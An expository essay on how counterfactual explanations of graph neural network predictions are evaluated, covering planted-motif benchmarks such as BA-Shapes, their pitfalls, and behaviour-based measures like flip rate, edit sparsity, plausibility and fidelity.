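# Judging Counterfactual Explanations by Prediction Flips, Edit Sparsity and Plausibility When No Correct Explanation Is Known

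## What a counterfactual explanation is and why its correct answer is usually unknown

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a machine-learning model to make a different prediction. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000, a counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan had the applicant earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such explanations for automated decisions. They had European data protection law in mind, and wanted to give refused applicants something they could act on or contest without learning how the model works.

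The model here is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". An explainer is a method that explains the classifier's predictions. We could judge an explainer by comparing its explanations with the correct ones, but for most classifiers nobody knows the correct explanations.

### The smallest change

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two halves. The classifier gave output p because certain variables had certain values; had those variables taken other values, with everything else the same, it would have given output p′. Many changes fit this description, so they add that the ideal one alters the values as little as possible. To find it, they search for the edited input x′ that minimises

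λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the classifier, x the original input, y′ the output wanted and d a measure of distance. The squared term shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, and the distance term shrinks as the edited input stays near the original. The search raises the weight λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to y′. It is much like training a classifier, except that training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, while this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

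Which change counts as "smallest" depends on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a first-year result slightly above the mean. They searched for the nearest input that would bring the predicted result to exactly the mean. With plain squared distance, that input had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each variable by how much it varies across students, it had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a general difficulty, because there is rarely a natural way to compare changes in features measured on different scales.

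### Graphs and graph neural networks

Much of the argument over how to judge counterfactuals concerns classifiers that work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships; in a molecule, they are atoms and bonds. A computer can store the edges as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Deleting an edge changes a 1 to a 0, and adding an edge does the reverse. Nodes usually have features too, such as a person's income.

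A graph neural network (GNN) predicts labels from a graph's edges and features together. In node classification, it labels single nodes, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it labels the whole graph, for instance by whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain.

GNNs work by passing information along edges. In each layer of the network, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result. For the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design, one layer computes

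H′ = σ(ÂHW)

H is a table with one row of numbers per node, which initially holds the node's features. Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from each node to itself and each entry scaled down according to how many edges its two nodes have. W holds the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After one layer, a node's row reflects its direct neighbours, and after two layers it also reflects their neighbours. More generally, *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) states that in a network with L layers, the part of the graph within L steps of a node fully determines the information behind that node's prediction.

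So the prediction for a person can change when a friend's income or other friendships change, even if nothing about that person does. This makes many more edits possible than on an ordinary loan form.

### Factual and counterfactual explanations

Most early explainers for GNNs gave factual explanations, which identify the part of the input that supports the prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) defines a factual explanation of a prediction f(G) as a subgraph that receives the same prediction as the whole graph G. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a graph that differs minimally from G, remains plausible and receives a different prediction.

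The whole graph trivially meets the factual definition, since it gets the same prediction as itself, so explainers look for a small subgraph. The counterfactual definition contains two vague words, "minimally" and "plausible". *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaces "minimally" with a budget in its task definition, which lets the explainer change at most κ edges, five by default. The paper's explainer, also called ATEX-CF, penalizes implausible changes during its search.

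*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a counterfactual explanation with two antibiotics. A model predicts that cephalexin will not treat an infection. The explanation is a set of changes to its atoms and bonds that turn it into amoxicillin, which the model predicts will work. One of these changes turns a six-sided ring into a five-sided one. A factual explanation would identify the parts of cephalexin that led to the unfavourable prediction, but leave the chemist to work out what to change.

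### Alice's loan

Zhang and colleagues use a smaller example that can be worked through completely. It comes from Loan-Decision, an artificial social network of 1,000 people. Under the dataset's labelling rule, a person gets a loan if their income is above 5 and they have more than 3 connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only 3 connections, so she fails the second condition, and the classifier predicts a rejection.

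If the classifier follows the rule exactly, an explainer that can only delete edges will find no counterfactual for Alice. Deleting one of her edges leaves her with two connections, and deleting more takes her even further from the threshold. Raising her income would not help either, because income is not why she was rejected. CF-GNNExplainer, a well-known method that *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes, can only delete edges. It learns which entries of the adjacency matrix to switch off. Under the loan rule, such a method can turn approvals into rejections but never the reverse.

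Factual explanations do no better, because Alice has three connections or fewer in any subgraph that contains her, so the rule still rejects her. Every such subgraph therefore passes the factual test, and the smallest is Alice by herself with no edges. A missing edge explains her rejection, and no part of the existing graph can show it.

Adding one edge gives Alice four connections, so she passes both conditions and the prediction becomes an approval. In a network of 1,000 people, there are 996 she is not yet linked to, and an edge to any one of them would flip the prediction. One of them might be a billionaire. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of an edit that flips the prediction but is implausible, because Alice has no realistic way to make such a connection and the advice is useless to her. They prefer a link to a peer, which she could plausibly make. Both edits flip the prediction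 by adding one edge, so neither the flip nor the number of edits distinguishes them.

An added edge can be useful even when nobody intends to create it. Villia and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts whether two drugs are safe to take together. It predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but would predict a raised risk of a hypersensitivity reaction if drug A also interacted with a third drug, C. Many drug interactions are missing from the records, so for a patient already taking C, the explanation is a reason to check whether the missing edge between A and C is real.

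### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

The Alice example worked because we assumed that the classifier follows the loan rule. In practice, nobody programs the rule into a GNN. Training uses data on people, edges and labels to adjust the network's weights until its predictions mostly match the labels. Many different internal rules could produce such predictions.

There is some reason to doubt that a GCN would learn this rule as written. The layer formula mixes Alice's features with those of her neighbours, scaled by their numbers of edges, and has no step that counts her connections and compares the count with three. Any sensitivity to a threshold has to come from that mixture. Under the loan rule, the billionaire edge is a fourth connection like any other. In a trained GCN, the billionaire's income also enters Alice's row, so the prediction could flip because she now has a very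 rich neighbour. The same edit would then have a different explanation, which nobody could infer from the published loan rule.

Zhang and colleagues' results on Loan-Decision are consistent with this. The same explainer flipped predictions for 68% of the people tested when the classifier was a GCN, 47% when it was a graph attention network and 44% when it was a graph transformer. If all three classifiers had learned the loan rule, their predictions should have been about equally easy to flip. The evidence is only suggestive, because the explainer's search may work less well on some designs.

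The gap between the two rules is the main reason it is hard to obtain a ground-truth explanation, meaning a part of the input declared in advance to be the correct explanation. A dataset's designer can declare why an example has its label, but an explanation of a prediction has to be about the classifier, and researchers call it faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier does. Wachter and colleagues made the same distinction using a person instead of a classifier. If a woman trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, then "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" correctly describes her belief, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy.

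*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways the two rules can differ. The data may contain more than one pattern that gives the right label, and the classifier may have learned only one of them. Or the classifier may be a weak predictor that relies on something else entirely. In either case, an explainer that correctly reports what the classifier does will score badly against the declared answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example from a synthetic dataset whose declared explanation is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle for a roof. The square or the triangle alone predicts the label nearly as well. A network that had learned to detect only triangles would make few mistakes, and "triangle" would be the right explanation of its predictions.

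Declared explanations are sometimes relevant to the classifier. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tested them on several graph datasets and found that the declared edges contained information crucial to correct predictions, while the remaining edges were uninformative. This is decent evidence that the classifiers depended on something inside the declared region, but it doesn't show which part they used or how. The test also needs a declared explanation, and one of the study's real datasets, on whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, had none.

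The correct explanation is also hard to read directly from the classifier. Even the small law-school network that Wachter and colleagues trained had 941 weights, none of which is a reason a person could use. Funke and colleagues compare collecting a ground-truth explanation to asking the trained model "what it was thinking about", which they call impossible.

Even someone who fully understood the classifier could also find many correct counterfactuals for one input. If the network did follow the loan rule exactly, Alice would have 996 one-edge counterfactuals, all equally small, and an answer key with one entry per input would mark most of them wrong. Funke and colleagues observe something similar for factual explanations, where two subsets of the input that share no elements can each be enough to produce the prediction.

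### Planting an answer or measuring behaviour

Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to plant a known answer in artificial data, usually a motif such as the house, and score explainers by how much of it they recover. Agarwal and colleagues use this method but try to fix its flaws with a synthetic graph generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial answers.

The alternative is behaviour-based evaluation, which does without a declared answer and scores an explanation by how the classifier responds to it and by properties of the edit. Zhang and colleagues argue that this frees their results from the mismatches described above, because they never compare an edit with a motif. The evaluation rests on three criteria:

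- Flip rate is the share of inputs for which the explainer finds an edit that changes the prediction. Villia and colleagues call it validity, a word that Funke and colleagues use for nearly the opposite, a factual explanation that keeps the prediction the same.
- Edit sparsity is how few parts of the input the explainer changed, as a count or as a fraction. Alice's new edge counts as one edit.
- Plausibility is how realistic the edited input is for its domain. Some authors use the same word for agreement with an explanation that a human would give, which is a different thing. For Alice, only plausibility can favour the peer over the billionaire.

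## Scoring explanations against planted motifs, and why the scores mislead

Researchers have tested most GNN explainers on artificial graphs with a planted answer. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, traces the practice to Ying and colleagues, who published a set of these graphs in 2019 with GNNExplainer, the first explainer designed specifically for GNNs. Later researchers tested their own explainers on the same graphs or close variants.

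### Houses, cycles and grids

The best known of these datasets is BA-Shapes. Its generator grows a random network of 300 nodes by the Barabási-Albert method, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many edges. It then attaches 80 houses, each with five nodes and six edges, to random nodes in this network and adds extra edges as noise. The classifier has to sort the 700 nodes into four classes: top of a house, middle of a house, bottom of a house, or not in a house.

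Tree-Cycles uses a binary tree as its base graph and six-node rings as its motifs. The classifier only has to decide whether a node belongs to a ring. Tree-Grid replaces the rings with three-by-three grids, which have twelve edges each. In all three datasets, the declared explanation for a node in a motif is the motif itself. Nodes outside the motifs have no declared explanation, so the evaluation leaves them out.

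Most explainers give each edge an importance score. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter applies a threshold to the scores to get a small subgraph and compares it with the motif. For a counterfactual, the experimenter compares the edges the explainer changed. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) defines accuracy as the percentage of a counterfactual's edges that belong to the ground-truth explanation. If an explainer deletes three edges and two of them are in the house motif, its accuracy is 67%.

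Some researchers score the whole ranking of edges instead of applying a threshold, which can make a poor explanation look excellent. They often use ROC AUC, the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random edge from elsewhere. For nodes in the middle of a house, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports a ROC AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer. The same explanations scored 0.51 on a precision-recall measure, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are in the motif. The average BA-Shapes node has about 1,100 edges within the network's reach, and at most six belong to its house. An explainer could rank 20 irrelevant edges above all six and still have a ROC AUC of about 0.98.

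### The 94% result

CF-GNNExplainer was an early counterfactual explainer for node classification, and its results show what a good score on these datasets looks like. It starts with every edge in place and gives each one an adjustable number. At each step, it drops the edges whose numbers fall below a threshold, runs the classifier on the remaining graph, and adjusts the numbers to push the prediction away from the original class while deleting as few edges as possible. After several hundred steps, it returns the smallest deletion it found that changed the prediction.

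In *CF-GNNExplainer*, Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022) reported at least 94% accuracy with fewer than three edges removed on average. The table also gives their results for a baseline that deletes edges at random until the prediction flips.

| Dataset | Predictions flipped | Mean edges removed | Motif accuracy | Motif accuracy of random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 94% | 63% |
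| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 96% | 77% |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 96% | 17% |

The random baseline does surprisingly well on the two tree datasets, probably because many of the edges near a motif node are motif edges. This makes the explainer's 94% accuracy on Tree-Cycles less impressive. Its 96% on BA-Shapes is impressive, but that figure excludes the 39% of nodes for which it found no counterfactual.

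It is also slightly unclear what the percentages measure. Lucic and colleagues write that an explanation is correct only if every deleted edge lies inside the motif, but their numbers look more like the share of deleted edges that do. When they turned GNNExplainer into a counterfactual method by deleting the edges it ranked highest, it scored 79% on Tree-Grid with either one or five deleted edges. If all five had to lie inside the motif, the score should have dropped.

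### Evidence outside the motif

*When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified five pitfalls in scoring explanations against planted motifs. One is that the classifier may not use the motif. Chaszczewicz gives the example of a dataset in which graphs of one class contain motif A and those of the other contain motif B. A network can classify every graph correctly by checking only for B and predicting the other class when B is absent. An explainer that highlights motif A then gets full marks for a wrong explanation, while one that correctly finds motif A unimportant gets none.

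Lucic and colleagues' results hint at such a default. One of their baselines deletes every edge in a node's immediate neighbourhood, leaving the node isolated. On Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this never flipped the prediction for a motif node. The classifier still put the node in the ring class when it was no longer part of a ring, so the ring can't be necessary for that prediction. But CF-GNNExplainer flipped some of these predictions by cutting a couple of ring edges, so the ring did affect the classifier's predictions. Perhaps a broken ring looks like a branch of the tree, and the classifier mainly responds to branches.

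### Half a house is enough

Another pitfall is redundant evidence. If the classifier can make its prediction from part of a motif, we should not expect an explainer to recover the rest.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* tests this on BA-Shapes by feeding a trained GCN different parts of the graph and measuring the entropy of its output. Entropy is low when the network puts most of its probability on one class, so a good explanation should produce low entropy.

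| Input to the network | Top nodes | Middle nodes | Bottom nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For bottom nodes, the house does clearly better than the alternatives. For top nodes, the house is barely better than the node alone, so it explains little of the network's confidence. The study's finding that the square or the triangle does nearly as well as the whole house comes from the left-hand middle nodes, where each gave about the same low entropy.

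I would not put much weight on the exact values, because a lone triangle is an odd input for a network trained on one large connected graph. The results still undermine the house as the single right answer. The study's proposed remedy is to try several candidate motifs for each type of node and take the one with the best entropy and prediction accuracy as the ground truth. That seems sensible, but it makes the ground truth depend on how the classifier behaves, which is close to behaviour-based evaluation.

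### Scoring well without consulting the classifier

A trivial method can also recover the motif. Personalized PageRank scores edges using a random walk that keeps jumping back to the node being explained. Edges near that node get high scores, and the calculation never uses the classifier. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that it gave the most accurate explanations of all the methods they compared on Ying and colleagues' datasets. I think this is the most damaging result for motif accuracy, because a score doesn't measure faithfulness if a method can get the highest one without any information about the classifier.

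The same study then ranked the methods on ten real datasets without declared explanations, scoring them by how predictions changed when the classifier received only the explanation or everything except it. Saliency, a simple method based on how sensitive the output is to each node's features, came first overall, although it had been among the least accurate on the synthetic graphs. The scoring method changed along with the data, so this reversal does not prove that the second ranking is right. Amara and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the real graphs' meaningful node features, which methods like saliency can use.

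Counterfactuals have trivial competitors too. On BA-Shapes, the baseline that isolates the node scored 99% for motif accuracy, against 96% for CF-GNNExplainer.

### Weak classifiers and different designs

A classifier that has learned the task badly may have no good reasons for its predictions. In a house motif, the top node and the two bottom nodes each have two edges within the motif, and the middle nodes have three. Suppose a poorly trained network relies only on each node's number of edges. It will confuse tops with bottoms, and an explainer that highlights the whole house will misdescribe how the network works, even where its predictions are right. The networks that Lucic and colleagues explained had test accuracies of at least 87%, so this could still have affected some of their explanations.

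Faber and colleagues' remaining pitfall concerns the network's design. A GCN scales neighbours' contributions by numbers of edges, so a house node's edge to the base graph changes the weight of its house edges, and the network has to use information from outside the motif. A design that only adds up its neighbours' numbers doesn't do this scaling. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions but need different explanations, while the answer key stays the same. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison by Longa and colleagues (2022), in which explainers worked well for some designs and failed for others.

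### Better benchmarks

Faber and colleagues recommended better synthetic data rather than giving up on ground truth, and they built three benchmarks: Infection, Community and one on negative evidence. According to Chaszczewicz, they thought the main alternative, testing an explanation by removing it from the graph, was worse. Removal can mislead when either of two motifs is enough for the prediction, and it gives the classifier inputs unlike its training data.

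The Infection benchmark is a random graph in which a small share of the nodes are infected. A node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the declared explanation is the path between them. A classifier is less able to get the label right without using the declared explanation here than with a house motif, because it needs the path to compute the distance. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, follows the original procedure and leaves out nodes that are five or more steps from the nearest infected node, since they have no path to recover.

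A node with two equally short paths again has more than one valid explanation, so researchers score only nodes with a single shortest path. This makes the ground truth more trustworthy, but in the version that *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) uses, only 974 of 5,000 nodes qualified.

The benchmark on negative evidence tests whether an explainer can identify edges that count against the prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* shows that GNNExplainer gives these edges an importance of zero, the same as irrelevant edges. With two classes, a workaround is to have GNNExplainer explain the other class, since it then keeps the opposing edges. A counterfactual explainer that only deletes edges has a similar limitation, because deleting opposing evidence strengthens the prediction.

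No method mastered all three benchmarks, Chaszczewicz reports. GNNExplainer and another explainer designed for graphs did poorly, and the gradient-based methods had mixed results.

### Declared answers in chemistry

A few real datasets come with declared explanations, and they raise similar problems. The most common example is predicting whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it damages DNA. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists two chemical groups, NH₂ and NO₂, as the ground truth. Agarwal and colleagues use a narrower ground truth, a carbon ring with either group attached. An explainer that highlights an NH₂ group not attached to a carbon ring would be correct by the survey's definition but not by theirs.

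NH₂ is a more doubtful motif than NO₂. Many harmless molecules contain it, including amino acids, so its presence alone is weak evidence of mutagenicity. A network might learn to use NH₂ only when it is next to a ring, or to ignore it and rely on NO₂. Scoring against an answer key that lists NH₂ would then penalize explainers for describing the network correctly.

### A generator designed to avoid the pitfalls

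Agarwal and colleagues built the ShapeGGen generator in response to Faber and colleagues. Users can vary the graph's size, the distribution of edges, whether linked nodes tend to be alike, and how many node features carry information about the label. ShapeGGen is meant to produce many datasets that resemble different real domains and have labels that a network can learn well.

They also changed the scoring. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index,

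TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the parts of the graph that are in both the explanation and the declared answer, FP those only in the explanation, and FN those only in the answer. If several answers are valid, the explainer gets the score for the one it matches best. An explainer that returns only the triangle scores 3/6, or 0.5, against a house. If the list of valid answers includes the triangle, it scores 1.

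Scoring explanations against planted motifs suits factual explanations better than counterfactual ones. A counterfactual that flips the prediction by deleting two of the house motif's six edges scores 2/6, although deleting more edges would make it a worse counterfactual.

SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, was the most accurate on average of eight explainers tested on ShapeGGen's node-classification datasets. Chaszczewicz notes that gradient-based methods did best on the three real datasets in the same study. The explainers were much less faithful when the planted motif was a house than when it was a triangle, so rankings based on one small motif may not carry over to larger ones.

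ShapeGGen looks like a clear improvement on BA-Shapes, but like any generator, it controls only the data. Evaluators still have to check that each trained network uses the planted motif before treating that motif as an explanation of the network's predictions.

### Do counterfactuals escape the pitfalls?

Zhang and colleagues accept all five pitfalls as valid criticisms of scoring against fixed motifs, but argue that none applies to their own explainer. I think they are right about the first pitfall and only partly right about the others.

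Scoring by prediction flips removes the mismatch with a fixed motif. Suppose the classifier checks for motif B and otherwise answers "A". An explainer can flip an "A" prediction by adding the edges that complete a B, and it gets credit for the flip without losing points for leaving motif A alone. An explainer that can only delete edges may find no flip, but its low flip rate then reflects a real limitation of the explainer.

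Redundant evidence still matters, and its effect depends on whether the edit deletes or adds. Suppose either of two motifs is enough for a prediction, and a graph contains both. Breaking one doesn't flip the prediction, so an explainer limited to a single deletion fails even though both motifs support the prediction. With a larger budget it can break both, but it then looks less sparse than an explainer working on a graph with one motif. The same problem arises in Infection when there are two equally short paths to an infected node, because cutting one leaves the distance unchanged. Motif benchmarks can drop such nodes from the test, whereas behaviour-based evaluation normally keeps them, which lowers the explainer's score. Additions are easier because, if neither motif is present, adding either one flips the prediction, and both edits deserve full credit.

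**Trivial explanations.** Flip rate alone can't rule out trivial explanations. On BA-Shapes, the baseline that isolates the node flipped 79% of predictions, compared with 61% for CF-GNNExplainer, and random deletion flipped all of them. Edit sparsity helps identify these baselines as trivial, because isolating the node took about 10.6 deletions on average and random deletion about 503. But it can't identify a trivial rule that flips predictions with one or two edits, so a comparison also needs simple baselines to show how easy the flips are. Zhang and colleagues' comparison on BA-Shapes includes seven other explainers and two methods for attacking GNNs, but no random or one-step baseline.

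**Weak classifiers.** Poor training no longer makes the answer key wrong, because an edit that flips a bad classifier's prediction still shows how that classifier behaves. But poor training does change the scores. If a network gives every input the same label, no explainer can flip anything. If its predictions are all close to the boundary between classes, almost any explainer will get a high flip rate with few edits. Amara and colleagues found a related effect using scores that needed no planted motif. On five real datasets, explainers generally did worse on predictions that the classifier had got wrong. A flip rate depends on both the explainer and the classifier, so it is of little use for judging either without the classifier's accuracy.

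The pitfall of differing network designs remains in some form, since Zhang and colleagues' own flip rates on Loan-Decision varied with the type of network. This variation is less of a problem than it would be with a motif, because different networks may need different edits. But a ranking of explainers on one design may not hold on another, which researchers can test by swapping the classifier.

Giving up the motif also removes a useful check. Lucic and colleagues used motif accuracy to check that their edits were informative and not adversarial, meaning that they did not merely exploit a weakness in the classifier. Zhang and colleagues' explainer flipped 83% of predictions on BA-Shapes with 1.24 edits on average, of which 1.21 were additions. They write that it reliably finds the minimal changes to the motifs, but their scores can't show this. An added edge that flips the prediction for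 a top node counts as one flip and one edit, whether it works by spoiling the shape of the house or by linking the node to a busy part of the base graph and swamping the information from the house.

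## Testing whether the edit flips the prediction

To test a counterfactual, an evaluator gives the edited input to the classifier and compares the new prediction with the original one. Over N inputs, an explainer's flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ′ is the edited version of input xᵢ, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An input for which the explainer finds no edit still counts towards N, so it lowers the score.

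Some explainers return several edited versions of each input. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) counts a success if at least one version flips the prediction, so returning more versions gives an explainer more chances to succeed. One baseline in the paper tries random edits, starting with the smallest sets and stopping at the first flip. On four artificial datasets with 25 nodes per graph, it flipped every prediction with fewer than 1.3 edits on average. A perfect flip rate on such graphs is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is good. The baseline ran out of time on larger search problems, and it flipped 65% of predictions for real molecules and 44% for graphs built from tweets.

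A counterfactual may exist even when an explainer fails to find one, so a flip rate is a lower limit on the share of predictions that some edit would flip. Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, prove that finding the smallest set of edge edits that flips a GNN's prediction is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Explainers rely on shortcuts that can miss a flip. On a network of Amazon products, CF-GNNExplainer flipped no predictions, while their own explainer, InduCE, which can add edges as well as delete them, flipped 46.5%.

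### Necessity, misclassification and confidence

Several scores resemble the flip rate, and the closest is necessity. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) define it in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* as the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the evaluator removes the explanation. If an explainer only deletes edges, the deleted edges are the explanation, and necessity equals the flip rate. But necessity doesn't apply to added edges, because the original graph doesn't contain them.

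Tan and colleagues measure both necessity, the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, and sufficiency, the share for which the explanation alone gives the original prediction. On a filtered set of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, CF-GNNExplainer scored 96% for necessity and 7% for sufficiency. Deleting the few bonds it selected nearly always changed the prediction, but those bonds alone rarely produced the original one. Tan and colleagues' own explainer, CF², searches for subgraphs that meet both conditions and scored 97% for necessity and 100% for sufficiency.

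Flip rate compares the classifier's predictions after the edit with its predictions before it, whereas misclassification rate compares predictions with the true labels. Suppose Alice gains a fourth connection and the classifier now approves her loan. The prediction has flipped, but it isn't a misclassification, because the loan rule also approves her with four connections. An edit can also flip a wrong prediction to the right one.

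It is easy to confuse a change from the model's original prediction with a mismatch with the true label. In *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025) reran five counterfactual explainers and attributed random deletion's perfect score in Lucic and colleagues' results to a comparison with true labels. But Lucic and colleagues define the score by comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. The random baseline more likely got a perfect score because it deletes about half the edges within reach at each attempt and makes many attempts.

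Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, remove this ambiguity by taking each graph's label from the classifier instead of the dataset. This matters because their main mutagenicity classifier classifies only 81% of test molecules correctly.

The drop in confidence is how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. With two classes, an edit that lowers this probability from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the prediction with a drop of only 0.04, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the prediction unchanged despite a drop of 0.44. The flip rate and the average drop can also rank explainers differently. On one of Villia and colleagues' artificial datasets, CF² flipped 61% of predictions with an average drop of 0.95, while D4Explainer, which generates edited graphs with a diffusion model, flipped all of them with an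 average drop of 0.89.

### Opposite meanings of "fidelity"

Both the flip rate and the drop in confidence appear in papers under the name "fidelity", and in one case the meaning is reversed. Lucic and colleagues define fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Gᵢ′) = f(Gᵢ)]

This is one minus the flip rate, so a good counterfactual explainer has low fidelity. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced an explainer called RCExplainer, instead uses

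fidelity = p(G) − p(G∖S)

where p is the probability of the originally predicted class, and G∖S is the graph without the explanation's edges S. Here, high fidelity is good. A fidelity of 0.1 is an excellent result by the first formula, with 90% of predictions flipped. By the second, it means that removing the explanation hardly affected the classifier.

*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) uses two versions of fidelity. Fidelity⁺ is the drop in probability after removing the explanation, and should be high. Fidelity⁻ is the drop when the classifier receives only the explanation, and should be low. Bechtoldt and Bender use "fidelity" more broadly, for how well an explanation describes what the classifier does, and measure it partly by checking the flips against a surrogate classifier.

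Researchers who use the same formula can get different results if they remove the explanation in different ways. The original tests of SubgraphX set the features of the explanation's nodes to zero but left their edges in place, so messages could still pass along those edges. When *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* blocked these messages, SubgraphX's fidelity fell significantly. The same study compares explainers only at equal sparsity, since fidelity may depend on how many edges the explanation contains.

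### Any other class or a chosen one

When a classifier has more than two classes, an evaluator has to decide whether any change in the prediction counts as a flip or only a change to a particular class. For example, the classifier sorts sentences in the Graph-SST5 dataset into five levels of sentiment. An edit that moves a sentence from the most negative level to the next one changes the predicted class, but it doesn't explain what would make the prediction positive.

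CF-GNNExplainer counts an edit as successful if it changes the prediction to any other class. So does the validity formula of Villia and colleagues, although their explainer can also search for a chosen class. They report that GIST, another recent explainer, can't control which class it reaches when there are more than two. Bechtoldt and Bender's formula counts only flips to a chosen class, but all four of their datasets have two classes, so the stricter requirement doesn't affect their results. With more than two classes, the rate at which an explainer reaches a chosen class can't exceed the rate at which it changes the class at all. Anyone using counterfactuals as advice needs the stricter test, because a refused applicant wants an approval, not just a different outcome.

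### Flips on inputs that cannot exist

Many explainers search for edits by making small adjustments in whichever direction moves the prediction most. An edge is either present or absent, so to make small adjustments possible, these explainers let it take any strength between 0 and 1 during the search. Atom types need similar treatment because a classifier usually receives an atom's type as a row of numbers, such as a 1 in the carbon column and 0 in the others. The search may produce a row with large numbers under both carbon and nitrogen.

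The classifier can still process these inputs, so it may output a different class. But no molecule has an atom that is both carbon and nitrogen, and no one can delete 40% of a bond. An evaluation that counts such flips as successes gives the explainer credit for explanations that no one can use.

Bechtoldt and Bender therefore convert every result to a real graph before scoring it. For each atom and bond, they keep only the type with the largest value. They set fractional edges to 1 or delete them, using a threshold of 0.5. They then run the classifier again and count the flip only if the prediction still changes. Suppose an explainer weakens three bonds from 1 to 0.6 and the prediction flips. Rounding restores all three bonds to 1, which gives back the original molecule, so the prediction no longer flips.

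The rounding affected two of the explainers that Bechtoldt and Bender compared. UCExplainer returned atoms and bonds with several types at once, and D4Explainer had tested its flips on fractional edges. After rounding, UCExplainer flipped only 16% of predictions on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, and D4Explainer only 14%. Bechtoldt and Bender don't give the rates before rounding, so it is unclear how much the rounding contributed to these low rates.

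CF-GNNExplainer avoids the problem by rounding at every step of its search, before it runs the classifier. CF² searches with fractional values and applies a threshold of 0.5 at the end. The somewhat arbitrary choice of 0.5 seems a minor problem, because an explainer's designers can choose another threshold, which might preserve more flips, and check the rounded graph before returning it. Rounding doesn't guarantee a possible molecule, since a carbon atom may still have too many bonds.

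### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers usually report the average number of edits only for inputs where the explainer succeeded, because a failure produces no counterfactual to measure. This can make a worse explainer look better. Suppose we test two explainers on 100 graphs. Explainer A flips the predictions for the 20 easiest graphs with one edit each and fails on the rest. Explainer B flips the same 20 with one edit each, and the other 80 with four edits each. A averages 1 edit, and B averages (20 × 1 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 3.4. B's average is higher only because it includes the 80 graphs on which A failed.

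Verma and colleagues found a similar pattern on BA-Shapes, the network with planted houses. They tested a version of InduCE that trains once and then handles new nodes, and a slower version that trains separately for each node.

| Explainer | Predictions flipped | Mean edits when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 63% | 1.31 |
| InduCE, trained once | 97% | 4.37 |
| InduCE, trained for each node | 100% | 1.30 |
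| InduCE, trained for each node, deletions only | 93% | 1.42 |

They conclude that CF-GNNExplainer solves only the easy cases, which makes its low average "deceptive". The comparison with the first version of InduCE supports this, but the last row suggests that these cases were easy for CF-GNNExplainer's search method, not that the others were hard to flip. Using only deletions, InduCE flipped 93% of predictions with 1.42 edits on average, so most of the nodes that CF-GNNExplainer missed probably needed only one or two deletions.

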